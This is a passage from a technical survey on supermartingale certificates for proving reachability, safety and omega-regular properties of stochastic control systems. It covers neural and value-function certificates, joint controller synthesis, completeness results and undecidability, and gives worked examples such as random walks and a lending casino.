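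In the usual loop, the learner reduces violations at sampled states, but the verifier checks interval bounds over cells. A network can have few violations at the sampled states and still fail verification because its bounds are too loose. In February 2026, Kong and colleagues removed this mismatch by training directly on the verifier's bounds.

The method divides the region into cells and computes bounds on $V$ and on the generator over each cell. The loss adds up the worst violations that these bounds allow. For example, a cell that touches the unsafe set contributes $(\beta-V_{\text{low}})^+$, where $V_{\text{low}}$ is the lower bound on $V$ over that cell. The edge of the region also counts as unsafe. The bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can tighten them while it improves the certificate. If the loss reaches zero, every condition holds at every state,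 and the network needs no separate verification.

The program periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy their condition comfortably. Kong and colleagues prove that if some setting of the weights satisfies every condition strictly, its loss becomes zero once the cells are small enough. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights.

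They compared this method with that of Neustroev and colleagues, from which they removed the requirement to stay in the goal. The target was 0.95 throughout, and the times are averages over five runs.

| System | Variables | Earlier method: cells | Time | Training on bounds: cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 49,306 | 129 s | 9,227 | 423 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 92,911 | 54 s | 607 | 14 s |
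| | 3 | 434,186 | out of memory | 7,319 | 640 s |
| | 4 | not tried | | 61,228 | 4,241 s |
| | 5 | not tried | | 342,208 | 114,282 s |

Training on the bounds needs far fewer cells, but on the pendulum it took more than three times as long. Going from four to five variables multiplied the time by 27, to almost 32 hours. These larger systems are also unusually regular, since each has linear drift and a controller that pushes every variable towards zero.

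### Sampling in place of a grid

For ten variables, Kong and colleagues used sampled states instead of a grid. They first trained a network in the ordinary way, then fixed every layer except the last. Since $V$ and the generator applied to it are both linear in the last layer's weights, they could find weights that satisfy the conditions at a million sampled states by solving a linear program, which took 94 seconds. The result would prove a success probability of 0.999994 if the conditions held everywhere.

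The method proves only that, with confidence $1-10^{-9}$, a newly sampled state violates the conditions with probability at most 0.00013. This does not bound the probability that a run fails, or even that it reaches a state where the conditions are violated.

In ten dimensions, the exceptional set can be large enough to surround the goal. Each variable in the example ranges from $-100$ to 100, and the goal is the cube in which all ten lie between $-25$ and 25. The larger cube from $-42$ to 42 has less than 0.02% of the total volume. A new sample from the paper's distribution lands between the two cubes with probability about 0.00012, so the guarantee can hold even if the conditions fail everywhere in this layer. But every run that starts outside the larger cube must cross the layer to reach the goal.

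Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is valid only if the conditions also hold on the exceptional set. The method is useful for finding a good candidate, but the conditions must still be verified on that set.

### Signs of failure

Sometimes the loop does not end on its own, and a time limit stops it. The learner may repair known violations but create new ones elsewhere, or the same hard violations may keep returning. The outcome can depend on the random seed, as in the test with four variables, where half the runs failed. The reported result can also be misleading. For example, the algorithm by Kong and colleagues returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its computing limit, although it has not shown that the conditions are unsatisfiable.

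In other cases, there are no hard violations, but the margin exceeds the expected decrease. The verifier then keeps splitting cells until time or memory runs out, as happened to the earlier method with three variables. Multiplying the certificate by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the decrease and the margin by the same factor. Training for smaller Lipschitz constants is more effective. To do this, Neustroev and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to the loss, and Badings and colleagues apply a similar penalty when training the initial controller.

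A network can also fail the check despite a low training loss. Kong and colleagues ran their linear program on each pre-trained network with the last layer fixed, and in every case at least one sampled state violated a condition. When the training loss itself uses the verifier's bounds, the sign of failure is a loss that stops falling before it reaches zero. They take this to mean that the grid is too coarse, so they add cells in the affected regions and restart training.

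## Finding a controller together with its certificate

An engineer who has yet to design the controller could build one first and then search for a certificate. If the search fails, she has to change the controller, often without knowing how. Searching for both together can be better, but the mathematics is harder.

### Products of unknowns

Suppose that the random walk goes up with probability $\tfrac12+\kappa$ and down with probability $\tfrac12-\kappa$, and that the designer can set $\kappa$ anywhere between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. (The walk used so far has $\kappa=0.01$.) For the template $V(x)=c_0+c_1x+c_2x^2$,

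$$PV(x)=V(x)+2\kappa\,c_1+(1+4\kappa x)\,c_2.$$

The condition is linear in the coefficients when $\kappa$ is fixed, so the verification methods apply, and it is linear in $\kappa$ when the coefficients are fixed. When both are unknown, it contains the products $\kappa c_1$ and $\kappa c_2$, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

The set of controller and certificate pairs that satisfy the decrease condition isn't convex. Let $c_2=0$ and require the expected value of $V$ to fall by at least 1 per step, so that $2\kappa c_1\le-1$. The pairs $\kappa=\tfrac14$, $c_1=-2$ and $\kappa=-\tfrac14$, $c_1=2$ both satisfy this. Their midpoint, $\kappa=0$, $c_1=0$, does not, because it gives a fair walk and a constant $V$.

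A controller that responds to the state makes the constraints even more complicated. If the next state is $x+u+w$ and the controller sets $u=\lambda_0+\lambda_1x$, the term $c_2x^2$ in $V$ contributes $c_2(1+\lambda_1)^2x^2$ to the post-expectation, which has degree three in the unknowns. The reachable states also depend on the controller, so Henzinger and colleagues always compute the supporting region as part of the control problem, whereas in verification the engineer can supply it.

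All the functions in a certificate must also satisfy their conditions under the same controller. For example, a robot may need to reach its charger without crashing. A safety certificate for a controller that keeps the robot still and a ranking supermartingale for one that drives it to the charger at full speed do not show that either controller meets both requirements. Henzinger and colleagues therefore require that, at every state, the same action and the same move of the automaton satisfy the conditions on both of their functions.

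### Alternating, or solving for everything at once

One remedy is to fix the controller and compute the best certificate for it, then fix the certificate and adjust the controller so that the conditions hold by a larger margin, and repeat. Each step is easier than searching for both at once, but the process can stop improving before it reaches the best pair.

For example, suppose that the walk starts at 10 with $\kappa=0.01$ and has 0 as its goal. We use the region $\{0,\dots,49\}$ and a straight line for the ranking function $V_1$. Since the walk drifts upwards, the line must slope downwards. Once such a line is fixed, only a positive $\kappa$ satisfies the ranking condition, so alternation never makes $\kappa$ negative. The proven probability therefore stays below 0.8, although the walk reaches 0 with probability 1 when $\kappa=-\tfrac14$. The parabola $V_1(x)=x(50-x)$ lets $\kappa$ cross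 zero, because it falls in expectation by at least 0.04 per step between 1 and 49 for every $\kappa$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$.

The other remedy is to solve for all the unknowns at once. Abate and colleagues add $\kappa$ to the unknown coefficients, remove the state with Handelman's theorem as before, and pass the result to Z3, which accepts products of unknowns. They compute the lower and upper bounds separately in verification, but in control they put the constraints for both into one problem, because the same $\kappa$ has to satisfy them. The neural methods of the previous section also adjust the controller and certificate together, by gradient descent, which can get stuck too.

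### Control experiments

In the 2025 experiments of Abate and colleagues, the task is to find a $\kappa$ that brings the probability of meeting the requirement into a given range. Four of the five systems are random walks. In the fifth, a counter starts at 1 and has to reach 20. At each step it goes up by one with probability $\kappa$, and otherwise drops to 0 and stays there. The last column of the table follows from the exact probabilities for these systems.

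| System and requirement | Target range | Time (s) | Values of $\kappa$ that meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from 10, $\mathsf{GF}(x=0)$ | 0.999 to 1 | 0.69 | at most about 0.000025 |
| Walk from 50, $(x\ge10)\,\mathsf{U}\,(x\ge100)$ | 0.95 to 1 | 12.93 | at least about 0.018 |
| Walk from 5 that must reach 0 before 6 | 0.187 to 1 | 4.22 | at most about −0.012 |
| Walk from 5 that must reach 20 before 0 | 0.542 to 1 | 4.26 | at least about 0.036 |
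| Counter, $\mathsf{GF}(x\ge20)$ | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.87 | about 0.9641 to 0.9643 |

For the second requirement, finding $\kappa$ and a certificate of degree 5 took 12.93 seconds, while verifying the walk with $\kappa=0.01$ at the same degree took 59.04 seconds. Control was faster because the solver only had to meet a target and could choose a $\kappa$ that made the target easy to meet. With $\kappa=\tfrac14$, the walk falls below 10 before reaching 100 with probability about $3\times10^{-20}$. The search for $\kappa$ is harder for the counter because the solver has to find a value in an interval about 0.0002 wide.

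The controller in all five systems is a single constant, but the method also allows controllers that depend on the state, as long as their form is fixed in advance.

Henzinger and colleagues compute a linear function of the system's state for each state of the automaton. Their controlled system starts with $x$ between 2 and 3 and moves from $x$ to $x+u+w$, where the controller chooses $u$ between $-2$ and 2, and $w$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The system stops if $x$ exceeds 100. Let $a$ mean $x\le0$ and $b$ mean $x\le100$. The solver met a target probability of 0.9999 for all five specifications tested, taking 0.39 seconds for $\mathsf{F}a$, 4.04 for $\mathsf{G}b$, 4.90 for $\mathsf{GF}a$, 18.90 for $b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ and 46.68 for $\mathsf{G}b\wedge\mathsf{F}a$.

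These control problems are easy because the constant controller $u=-2$ moves the state down by at least 1 at every step, whatever the noise, and so meets all five requirements with certainty. The experiments show that a solver can handle the joint search on a system with one variable, but they don't show that it can find a controller when some risk is unavoidable.

### Splitting a task into steps

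For a long task, a single controller and certificate may be too hard to find, so the engineer can split the task into reach-avoid steps, such as "get to the door" and "get from the door to the charger", and find a controller and certificate for each. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues took this approach in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023).

Suppose that step $i$ succeeds with probability at least $p_i$ from every state in its initial set, and that the goal of each step lies inside the initial set of the next. Then the whole task succeeds with probability at least

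$$p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n.$$

Every run that reaches the door is then in a state where the next certificate applies, so the next step succeeds with probability at least $p_2$ conditional on everything that has happened, and the steps need not be independent. The combined controller only has to keep track of which step it is on.

If each of ten steps succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the bound for the whole sequence is $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$. To guarantee 0.99 overall, each step needs a bound of about 0.999, which raises the level $\beta$ of its reach-avoid supermartingale from 100 to about 1,000. If there are several routes, we can find the one with the best bound by giving each step the length $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the step's probability bound, and computing the shortest path.

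Splitting a task into steps need not lower the bound on the probability of success. For example, the robot that moves like the upward-drifting walk, with $\kappa=0.01$, might have to get from 116 metres to a charger at 400 metres, with a stairwell at 0. If we add intermediate goals at 200 and 300 metres, the exact probabilities of the three steps multiply to 0.9903, the same as for the undivided task, because the robot can enter each intermediate goal at only one position. If it could arrive anywhere in a wide doorway, the next bound would have to hold from the worst position in the doorway, and the product could be lower than the true probability.

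Composition also doesn't directly cover tasks that never end. If a robot completes each round trip with probability exactly 0.99, it has about an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and it eventually fails with probability 1. The lower bound on the probability of success can stay positive over unlimited time only if the failure probabilities of the steps have a finite sum.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* lists this work and a later paper, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange and colleagues, 2025), among methods that learn reach-avoid certificates with neural networks. It adds that no method yet learns supermartingale certificates from data for omega-regular properties in general.

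### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its algorithms also estimate a value function, the expected total reward from each state under the current controller, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(s)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(X_t)\;\Big|\;X_0=s\Big],\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* shows how to choose the reward $r$ so that $J$ yields a Streett supermartingale. If this worked in practice, an engineer could get the certificate from ordinary training software and would only have to check it.

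Take a Streett pair $(A,B)$. The reward is 1 at every state in $B$ and at every state from which the run is certain never to visit $A$ or $B$ again. Elsewhere it is 0. The total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-J(s)$$

is non-negative. At a state without reward, $J(s)=\gamma\,PJ(s)$, and therefore

$$PJ(s)-J(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,J(s).$$

So $J$ rises in expectation, because the run has come one step closer to its reward, and $W$ falls by the same amount. Now suppose that, from every state in $A$ but not in $B$, the expected time until the first reward is at most $H$. Then $J(s)$ is at least the expected value of $\gamma$ to the power of that time, which by Jensen's inequality is at least $\gamma^H$. Hence $W$ falls by at least

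$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}.$$

The value of $W$ may rise in $B$, but never above $1/(1-\gamma)$. Once the run can no longer visit $A$ or $B$, $W$ stays at 0. All the Streett conditions therefore hold, provided the run is certain to reach a reward from every state of a region it cannot leave.

For $H=100$, $\varepsilon$ is largest at $\gamma=0.99$, where it is 0.0037. For $H=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ is only $4\times10^{-7}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, but 0.00037 at $\gamma=0.999$.

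The bound on the expected time excludes some simple cases, such as the earlier walk that goes down with probability 0.51 and moves from 0 back to 1. $V(x)=x$ certifies that this walk keeps returning to 0. But with reward 1 at 0 and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected decrease in $W$ per step is only about $4\times10^{-7}$ at $x=100$, and it keeps shrinking as $x$ grows. $W$ is therefore not a certificate on this unbounded region, because no fixed $\varepsilon>0$ is a lower bound on the decrease everywhere.

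The reward also requires the engineer to know from which states the run will never visit $A$ or $B$ again, and this depends on the controller. She doesn't need this if the requirement is only to visit $B$ infinitely often, as with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For other cases, the paper offers a reward that depends only on the requirement. It pays $r_B$ in $B$, charges a penalty $r_A$ in $A$ outside $B$, and is 0 elsewhere. The discount $\gamma$ applies only at states with a reward or penalty. If the expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is at most $H$ from every state in the region, and

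$$\frac{r_B}{r_A}\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{H+1}}-1\right),$$

then $r_B/(1-\gamma)-J$ is a Streett supermartingale that falls by at least $r_A\gamma^H$ where it must. For $\gamma=0.99$, $H=100$ and $r_A=1$, the fall is 0.37, but $r_B$ has to be at least 176, so the certificate can take values up to 17,600.

The experiments use a 20-by-20 grid with walls, holes and labelled zones. A move goes in the intended direction with probability $2/3$ and to each side with probability $1/6$. For each of eight requirements, the paper compares a controller that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The value functions are computed by solving linear equations rather than learned. Both rewards gave valid certificates for all eight controllers that satisfy their requirements with probability 1, and the check failed for the other eight.

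One of the rejected controllers satisfies its requirement with probability 0.83, according to PRISM. The method gives no bound on this probability because the theorems cover only almost-sure properties. Adding a stochastic invariant, as in Abate and colleagues' quantitative rule, could in principle provide a bound.

On larger systems, $J$ would be an estimate. An error of up to $\delta$ at each state can shrink the fall in $W$ by up to $2\delta$. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.0037$, the error would have to stay below 0.0018 on a function that can range from 0 to 100. With the reward that includes penalties, the exact certificate stays level in expectation outside $A$ and $B$, so even a tiny error can make it rise. As with neural certificates, an estimate that passes the check at every state is still valid, even if nobody can confirm the theorem's assumptions. But the check requires the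 transition probabilities, which many learning algorithms don't need.

### Learned bounds on reaching a goal

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train controllers to reach a goal safely with at least a given probability and, subject to that requirement, to keep costs low. One example is a warehouse vehicle that must get to a loading dock without hitting anyone while using as little battery power as possible. They call any function that never exceeds the true probability of success a reach-avoid probability certificate.

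Their certificate, rescaled here, is a function $v$ that equals 1 in the goal and $-1$ at unsafe states. Everywhere else it satisfies

$$v(s)=\max\big(-g(s),\;\gamma\,Pv(s)\big),$$

where $g$ is a positive function that the designer chooses. We can see that $v$ is a lower bound by comparing it with the true probability $p$. Suppose that $v$ exceeded $p$ by as much as $D>0$ somewhere. This cannot happen in the goal or at unsafe states, or where $v$ is negative. Elsewhere, $v=\gamma Pv\le\gamma(Pp+D)\le p+\gamma D$. So the excess is at most $\gamma D$ everywhere, which is less than $D$, a contradiction.

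The discount removes the need for a ranking function, because it ensures that a run that never reaches the goal contributes nothing positive. But a run that succeeds after $T$ steps counts only as $\gamma^T$. On the upward-drifting walk, with 0 as the goal and no unsafe states, the true probability from 10 is 0.67. The bound is 0.20 for $\gamma=0.99$, 0.50 for $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.64 for $\gamma=0.9999$.

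To offset this, Pan and colleagues divide $v$ by an estimate of the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. They state that this quotient is not a certified bound. It can exceed the true probability of success if the estimate is too low. Training uses the quotient to decide in which states the controller is already reliable enough to focus on cost, so the trained controller has no proven bound on that probability.

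In simulations with a target of 0.5 and noisy actions, controllers trained this way reached the goal safely in 94% of runs on a hopping robot and 80% on a running one. Controllers trained for the same amount of time with an older equation, which provides a signal only when a run reaches the goal, succeeded in 32% and 44% of runs. The function $g$ explains the difference because it can guide the learner before any run has reached the goal.

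A neural network satisfies the equation for $v$ only approximately. If we can show that the two sides differ by at most $\delta$ at every state, then by the argument above, $v(s)-\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is still a lower bound on the probability of success. The table gives this bound for the walk, using a network whose value at 10 is exact but which may violate the equation by up to 0.0001 at any state.

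| $\gamma$ | Value at 10 | Proven probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9999 | 0.64 | none |

A discount factor closer to 1 gives a tighter bound when the solution is exact, but also magnifies every error. As with other neural certificates, training limits the error only at the states it samples, so $\delta$ has to come from a verifier with a model of the system.

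## What to conclude when the search fails or the bound is loose

A search that finds no certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. The random walk that goes up with probability 0.51 reaches 0 from 10 with probability 0.670, but a solver that uses a parabola for $V_0$ can't prove even 0.5. A loose bound is just as hard to interpret, because a system with a certified bound of 0.82 may fail with probability 0.67 or 0.01. An engineer needs to know which of four explanations applies before she changes the controller.

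| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false. | The walk reaches 0 from 10 with probability at least 0.7. | Certify an upper bound below the target. |
| The proof rule cannot express a proof. | A fair walk keeps returning to 0. | Look for infinite expected times. |
| The template is too weak. | The walk reaches 0 with probability at least 0.5, and $V_0$ is a parabola. | Change the shape or degree of the template. |
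| The solver gave up. | The search needs 88 seconds, and the time limit is 60. | Lower the target and see whether the solver succeeds. |

### Telling the explanations apart

If an exact solver such as Z3 reports that the constraints have no solution, it has proved that none exists. For constraints from Farkas' lemma, this means that no linear certificate exists on the given region. For constraints from Handelman's or Putinar's theorem, a certificate of the chosen degree may still exist, but its proof would need more products or larger sums of squares.

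A timeout does not show whether the claim is true or false. The engineer can then lower the target, for example from 0.5 to 0.1. If the solver finds a certificate for 0.1 and reports no solution for 0.5, it can handle the problem and is not the cause of the failure. If it times out at 0.1 too, the constraints are probably too hard for it, and fixing some of the unknowns, such as the region, helps.

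An upper bound from the negated requirement can show that the claim is false. For the walk, this bound is 0.671, which rules out 0.7. Calculating the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps can also refute a false safety claim. If 0 counts as failure, the walk fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.59, so no certificate can prove a failure probability of 0.5 or less. If each state has finitely many possible next states with known probabilities, this calculation eventually refutes every false claim that the failure probability is at most $q$, because the probability of failing within $k$ steps rises towards the true failure probability as $k$ grows and so eventually exceeds $q$.

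Telling a weak template from a weak rule is harder. Most of the rules so far require some expected time to be finite, and simulation can reveal when it isn't. A fair random walk that starts at 1 takes about 160 steps on average to reach 0 if we stop every run after 10,000 steps, and about 1,600 if we stop after a million. An average that keeps growing with the time limit suggests that the expected time is infinite, in which case a polynomial of higher degree won't help.

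### Certificates that must exist

For safety, the proof rule is never the reason that a search fails or a bound is loose. Let $V_0(s)$ be the probability that a run from $s$ ever leaves the region $I$. Outside $I$ it equals 1. Inside $I$, a run leaves exactly when its continuation from the next state does, so $PV_0(s)=V_0(s)$. So $V_0$ is a certificate, and it is the smallest one because every certificate is an upper bound on it. If $I$ contains all the safe states, a certificate that the failure probability is at most $q$ exists exactly when that bound is true. Abate and Ichtchenko cite this as a standard result for general state spaces, including continuous ones.

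However, the exit probability may not have a usable formula. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* notes that even simple programs can terminate with a transcendental probability, one that solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. When a search for a safety certificate fails on a true claim, the cause is the template or the solver.

For requirements on endless behaviour, the engineer also needs a suitable region. Abate and colleagues proved that one exists for every shift-invariant requirement. It is the region $I$ where the satisfaction probability $h$ exceeds a small number $\delta$. Restricting the analysis to $I$ loses at most $\delta$ of the satisfaction probability, because $h$ tends to 0 or 1 along almost every run.

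The paper's plot shows ten simulated runs of the upward-drifting walk, where the requirement is to reach 0. The value of $h$ starts at 0.67, jumps to 1 if the walk hits 0, and otherwise falls towards 0 as the walk climbs.

In a finite system, $h$ has a smallest positive value, and we can choose $\delta$ below it. A run that leaves $I$ then has no chance of meeting the requirement, so the region gives the exact probability. If the requirement holds with probability 1, we can take $I$ to be the set of states where $h=1$. Since $h$ is a martingale and never exceeds 1, it stays at 1 once it is there, so this region also gives the exact probability.

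In an infinite system with a probability below 1, an exact region may not exist. For the walk from 10, every usable region counts as failures some runs that later reach 0, so it proves a bound below 0.6703. *Sound and Complete Certificates for Quantitative Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* claimed that a single region always suffices. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana refuted this with a program that ends with probability 1/2, and repaired the rule by requiring a sequence of regions, the $n$th of which may lose up to $1/n$. An engineer is therefore better off setting the target slightly below the probability she believes to be true.

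### The lending casino

A certificate needs both a suitable region and functions that prove the requirement holds with probability 1 inside it. These functions may not exist even when a suitable region does.

Abate and Ichtchenko show this with the casino gambler mentioned earlier, who starts with 1 dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. She is certain to fall into debt, though the expected time until she does is infinite. When her wealth is negative, the casino lets her continue on credit but biases the coin against her. Suppose she then wins each bet with probability 0.45. There is no limit on her wealth or her debt. The casino wants to know whether she will eventually be in debt for good.

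With probability 1, she eventually falls into debt and never recovers. She is certain to fall into debt again after every recovery, but once she is a dollar in debt, she gets back to zero with probability only $0.45/0.55=9/11$. The probability that she recovers $k$ times is therefore at most $(9/11)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows.

The Streett form requires her to be solvent only finitely often. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall in expectation by at least some $\varepsilon>0$ whenever she is solvent, and never rise in expectation otherwise. The expected number of solvent steps would then be at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. But the expected time before her first debt is already infinite, so no such function exists. According to Abate and Ichtchenko, all earlier certificates for omega-regular properties that take ordinary numbers as values fail on this example.

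In this case, the quantitative rule can prove that she ends up in debt for good with probability at least 0.9935. This is because she leaves the region where her wealth is below 1,000 with probability 0.0065, and the expected number of solvent steps inside that region is finite. Raising the limit above 1,000 brings the bound closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

The fair walk that moves from 0 back to 1 is certain to keep returning to 0, as required, but the best lower bound the same rule can give on the probability that it does so is 0. As we saw, no suitable function exists on the full state space, and the walk is certain to leave any smaller region because it visits every number.

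### Absorbing regions

Abate and Ichtchenko repaired the rule by splitting the proof into smaller claims. For each Streett pair $(A,B)$, the engineer chooses an absorbing region $J$ inside $I$ and outside $A$, such that

- from every state in $J$, the run visits $A$ again with probability at most some $\gamma<1$,
- from every state in $I$, the run is certain to visit $B$ or $J$ at a later step, or to leave $I$.

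The requirement then holds with at least the probability of staying in $I$. Suppose a run stays in $I$ forever. With probability 1, it visits $B$ or $J$ infinitely often. If it visits $B$ infinitely often, it satisfies the pair. Otherwise, it visits $J$ infinitely often, and to visit $A$ infinitely often too, it would have to travel from $J$ to $A$ infinitely many times. It makes $k$ such trips with probability at most $\gamma^k$, so with probability 1 it visits $A$ only finitely often, which also satisfies the pair.

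Suitable regions always exist. Given a region $I$ in which almost every run that stays satisfies the pair, let $J$ be the set of states in $I$ but outside $A$ from which the run returns to $A$ with probability at most 1/2. On a run that visits $A$ only finitely often, the probability of another visit tends to 0, so the run ends up in $J$. On general state spaces, the method therefore covers every requirement that holds with probability 1, and comes within any $\varepsilon$ of the true probability otherwise.

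For the casino, $I$ is the whole state space and $J$ is the set of debts. The first condition follows from a safety certificate that equals $(9/11)^d$ when she owes $d$ dollars and 1 when she is solvent, which gives $\gamma=9/11$. We still have to prove that she is certain to fall into debt, even though the expected time until she does is infinite.

### Proving termination without a finite expected time

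This last step needs a rule for almost-sure termination that does not rely on ranking supermartingales. Abate and Ichtchenko use two existing rules. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana separate the distance to the goal from the likelihood of getting far away from it. Their rule requires two functions that are 0 at the goal:

- $W$, which is positive elsewhere and never rises in expectation,
- $U$, a whole number such that, for every level $r$, the states with $W\le r$ have a largest value of $U$, and from each of them outside the goal $U$ falls with at least some fixed probability $p_r>0$.

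Since $W$ need not fall in expectation, the expected time can be infinite. For the solvent gambler with $w$ dollars, both functions can be $w+1$, the distance to a debt of 1 dollar. The expected value of this distance stays constant, and the distance falls with probability 1/2.

$W$ is 2 when she starts with 1 dollar, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches a level $r$ is at most $2/r$. While $W$ stays below $r$, at most $r$ losses in a row would put her in debt, and such a streak always has probability at least $2^{-r}$. She cannot avoid one forever, so either she falls into debt or $W$ reaches $r$. The probability that she falls into debt is therefore at least $1-2/r$ for every $r$, so it is 1.

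Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also proved that these functions exist whenever a program with discrete random choices ends with probability 1. For $U$, we can take the smallest number of steps in which the program could end. To build $W$ for a Markov chain, number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the goal as state 0. Almost every run ends after visiting finitely many states, so the probability of ever visiting a state numbered $n$ or higher tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Pick numbers $n_1,n_2,\dots$ so large that, from each of the states $0,\dots,j$, this probability is at most $2^{-j}$ for $n=n_j$. Then let

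$$W(s)=\sum_j \Pr(\text{a run from } s \text{ ever visits a state numbered } n_j \text{ or higher}).$$

The sum is finite at every state because its terms eventually halve. Each term is an exit probability, so it doesn't rise in expectation. High-numbered states have many terms equal to 1, so the sum is below any given level at only finitely many states, and $U$ has a largest value on them. If the program has only finitely many states, a constant positive $W$ outside the goal is enough. The construction uses probabilities that the engineer doesn't know, so it proves that $W$ exists but doesn't give a way to compute it.

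McIver, Morgan and colleagues published the other rule in 2018. It uses a single supermartingale, which must also fall by at least $d(v)$ with probability at least $p(v)$ from every state where its value is $v$. The functions $d$ and $p$ are positive and never increase with $v$. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved this rule complete, although researchers had conjectured that it was incomplete.

But a single function can be very hard to find. In one of their examples, a program starts with $x=2$. In each round it either replaces $x$ by $2^x$ or starts counting $x$ down to 0, each with probability 1/2. After four replacements, $x$ is $2^{65536}$. A non-negative supermartingale can at most double in each round, so it is at most 32 times its starting value when the countdown from $2^{65536}$ starts, and it must fall a little at each of the $2^{65536}$ steps. With two functions, $U$ can be roughly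 $x$, while $W$ rises by 1 with each replacement, falls by 1 when the countdown starts, and need not fall at every step after that.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee a polynomial certificate. For example, a fair walk on a two-dimensional grid is certain to reach the origin. If it starts next to the origin, the probability that it reaches distance $R$ before the origin is roughly proportional to $1/\log R$. The smallest value of $W$ at distance $R$ can therefore grow no faster than $\log R$. But $W$ must grow in every direction, and a polynomial that does so grows at least as fast as some positive power of $R$, so no polynomial works, whatever its degree.

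Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana propose $W=\sqrt{\ln(1+R)}$ for this walk and claim that it never rises in expectation outside the origin. This is false at (1, 1), where $W$ is 0.939 and its expected next value is 0.958. The claim holds far from the origin, and their conclusion is still correct. The potential kernel, a standard function in the theory of random walks, grows like $\log R$ and equals its expected next value everywhere except at the origin.

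### A hierarchy of stronger certificates

*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* strengthens the rules in another way. Kura and Unno keep a single certificate for each Streett pair but change its conditions or the kind of values it takes. Three examples show that the levels of the hierarchy differ in what they can prove.

The weakest certificates, Streett supermartingales, fail on a program with no randomness. The program sets $m$ to $n$, counts $m$ down to 0, adds 1 to $n$, and repeats. The requirement is that it visits the countdown states $A$ only finitely often or the states $B$ between rounds infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by $n\varepsilon$ during the $n$th countdown but could rise by at most a fixed $M$ between countdowns, so it would eventually become negative. If we drop the limit $M$, the function can be $m+1$ during the countdown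 and 0 between rounds. Such a generalised certificate exists exactly when the expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is finite from every state.

In the next example, the system jumps from 0 to 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then counts down by 1 at each step. Let $A$ be the numbers from 2 upwards and $B$ the number 1. From 0, the expected number of steps in $A$ before reaching 1 is infinite, so a certificate that assigns a single number to each state cannot work. A pair of numbers does work, with $(1,0)$ at 0 and $(0,x-1)$ elsewhere, because the expected value of the second entry may rise by any amount, even to infinity, when the first entry falls by at least 1 in expectation.

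| Certificate | Value at each state | A true claim it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Streett supermartingale | A number | The countdown that grows each round |
| Generalised | A number | The random jumps from 0 |
| Lexicographic | A list of numbers | The fair walk returns to 0 infinitely often |
| Distribution-valued | A probability distribution | None |

Kura and Unno have an algorithm that searches for lexicographic certificates, and their prototype solved examples that Streett supermartingales cannot handle. They know of no algorithm that computes distribution-valued certificates. So if the search for a Streett supermartingale fails and the expected times look infinite, a lexicographic certificate is the practical one to try next.

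The rules of Abate and Ichtchenko prove the fair walk's return with ordinary numbers, but they need more parts. For a single Streett pair, the version based on $U$ and $W$ needs four functions and two regions, while the 2025 rule needs two functions and one region. Nobody has yet automated the search. The completeness results for Abate and Ichtchenko's concrete certificates cover only systems whose states can be listed, which excludes a drone's heights and speeds. A complete rule for such unlistable systems would follow from a complete rule for almost-sure termination, which is still missing. It is also unknown whether the decomposition into absorbing regions extends to Markov decision processes, although the termination rules do allow an opponent to make choices if there are finitely many options at each step.

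### No algorithm finds every certificate

A better algorithm cannot remove all these difficulties, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ends with probability 1. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that this problem is among the hardest in a class called $\Pi^0_2$. A program ends with probability 1 if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a number of steps $k$ within which it ends with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For any one $\varepsilon$, a computer can find $k$ by searching, if it exists, but it would have to do this for infinitely many values of $\varepsilon$.

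The ordinary halting problem is easier in one respect, because we can confirm that a program without randomness halts by running it for long enough. No algorithm can confirm every true case of termination with probability 1, however long it runs.

This limits how useful a complete proof rule can be. Suppose a rule had a certificate for every true case and a computer could always check a proposed certificate. The computer could then try all possible certificates one by one and eventually confirm every true case, which is impossible. So under a complete rule, some true cases have only certificates that no algorithm can reliably check. Tarski's algorithm can check polynomial certificates for programs with polynomial updates, so some programs that end with probability 1 have no polynomial certificate of any degree.

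Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that their rule is complete relative to arithmetic. The rule reduces termination to finitely many statements about rational numbers, and it succeeds if we can prove every true statement of this kind. No computer program can do that in general, so an engineer who has tried several templates and rules without success cannot expect to find out for certain whether a certificate exists.

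### Checking a loose bound by simulation

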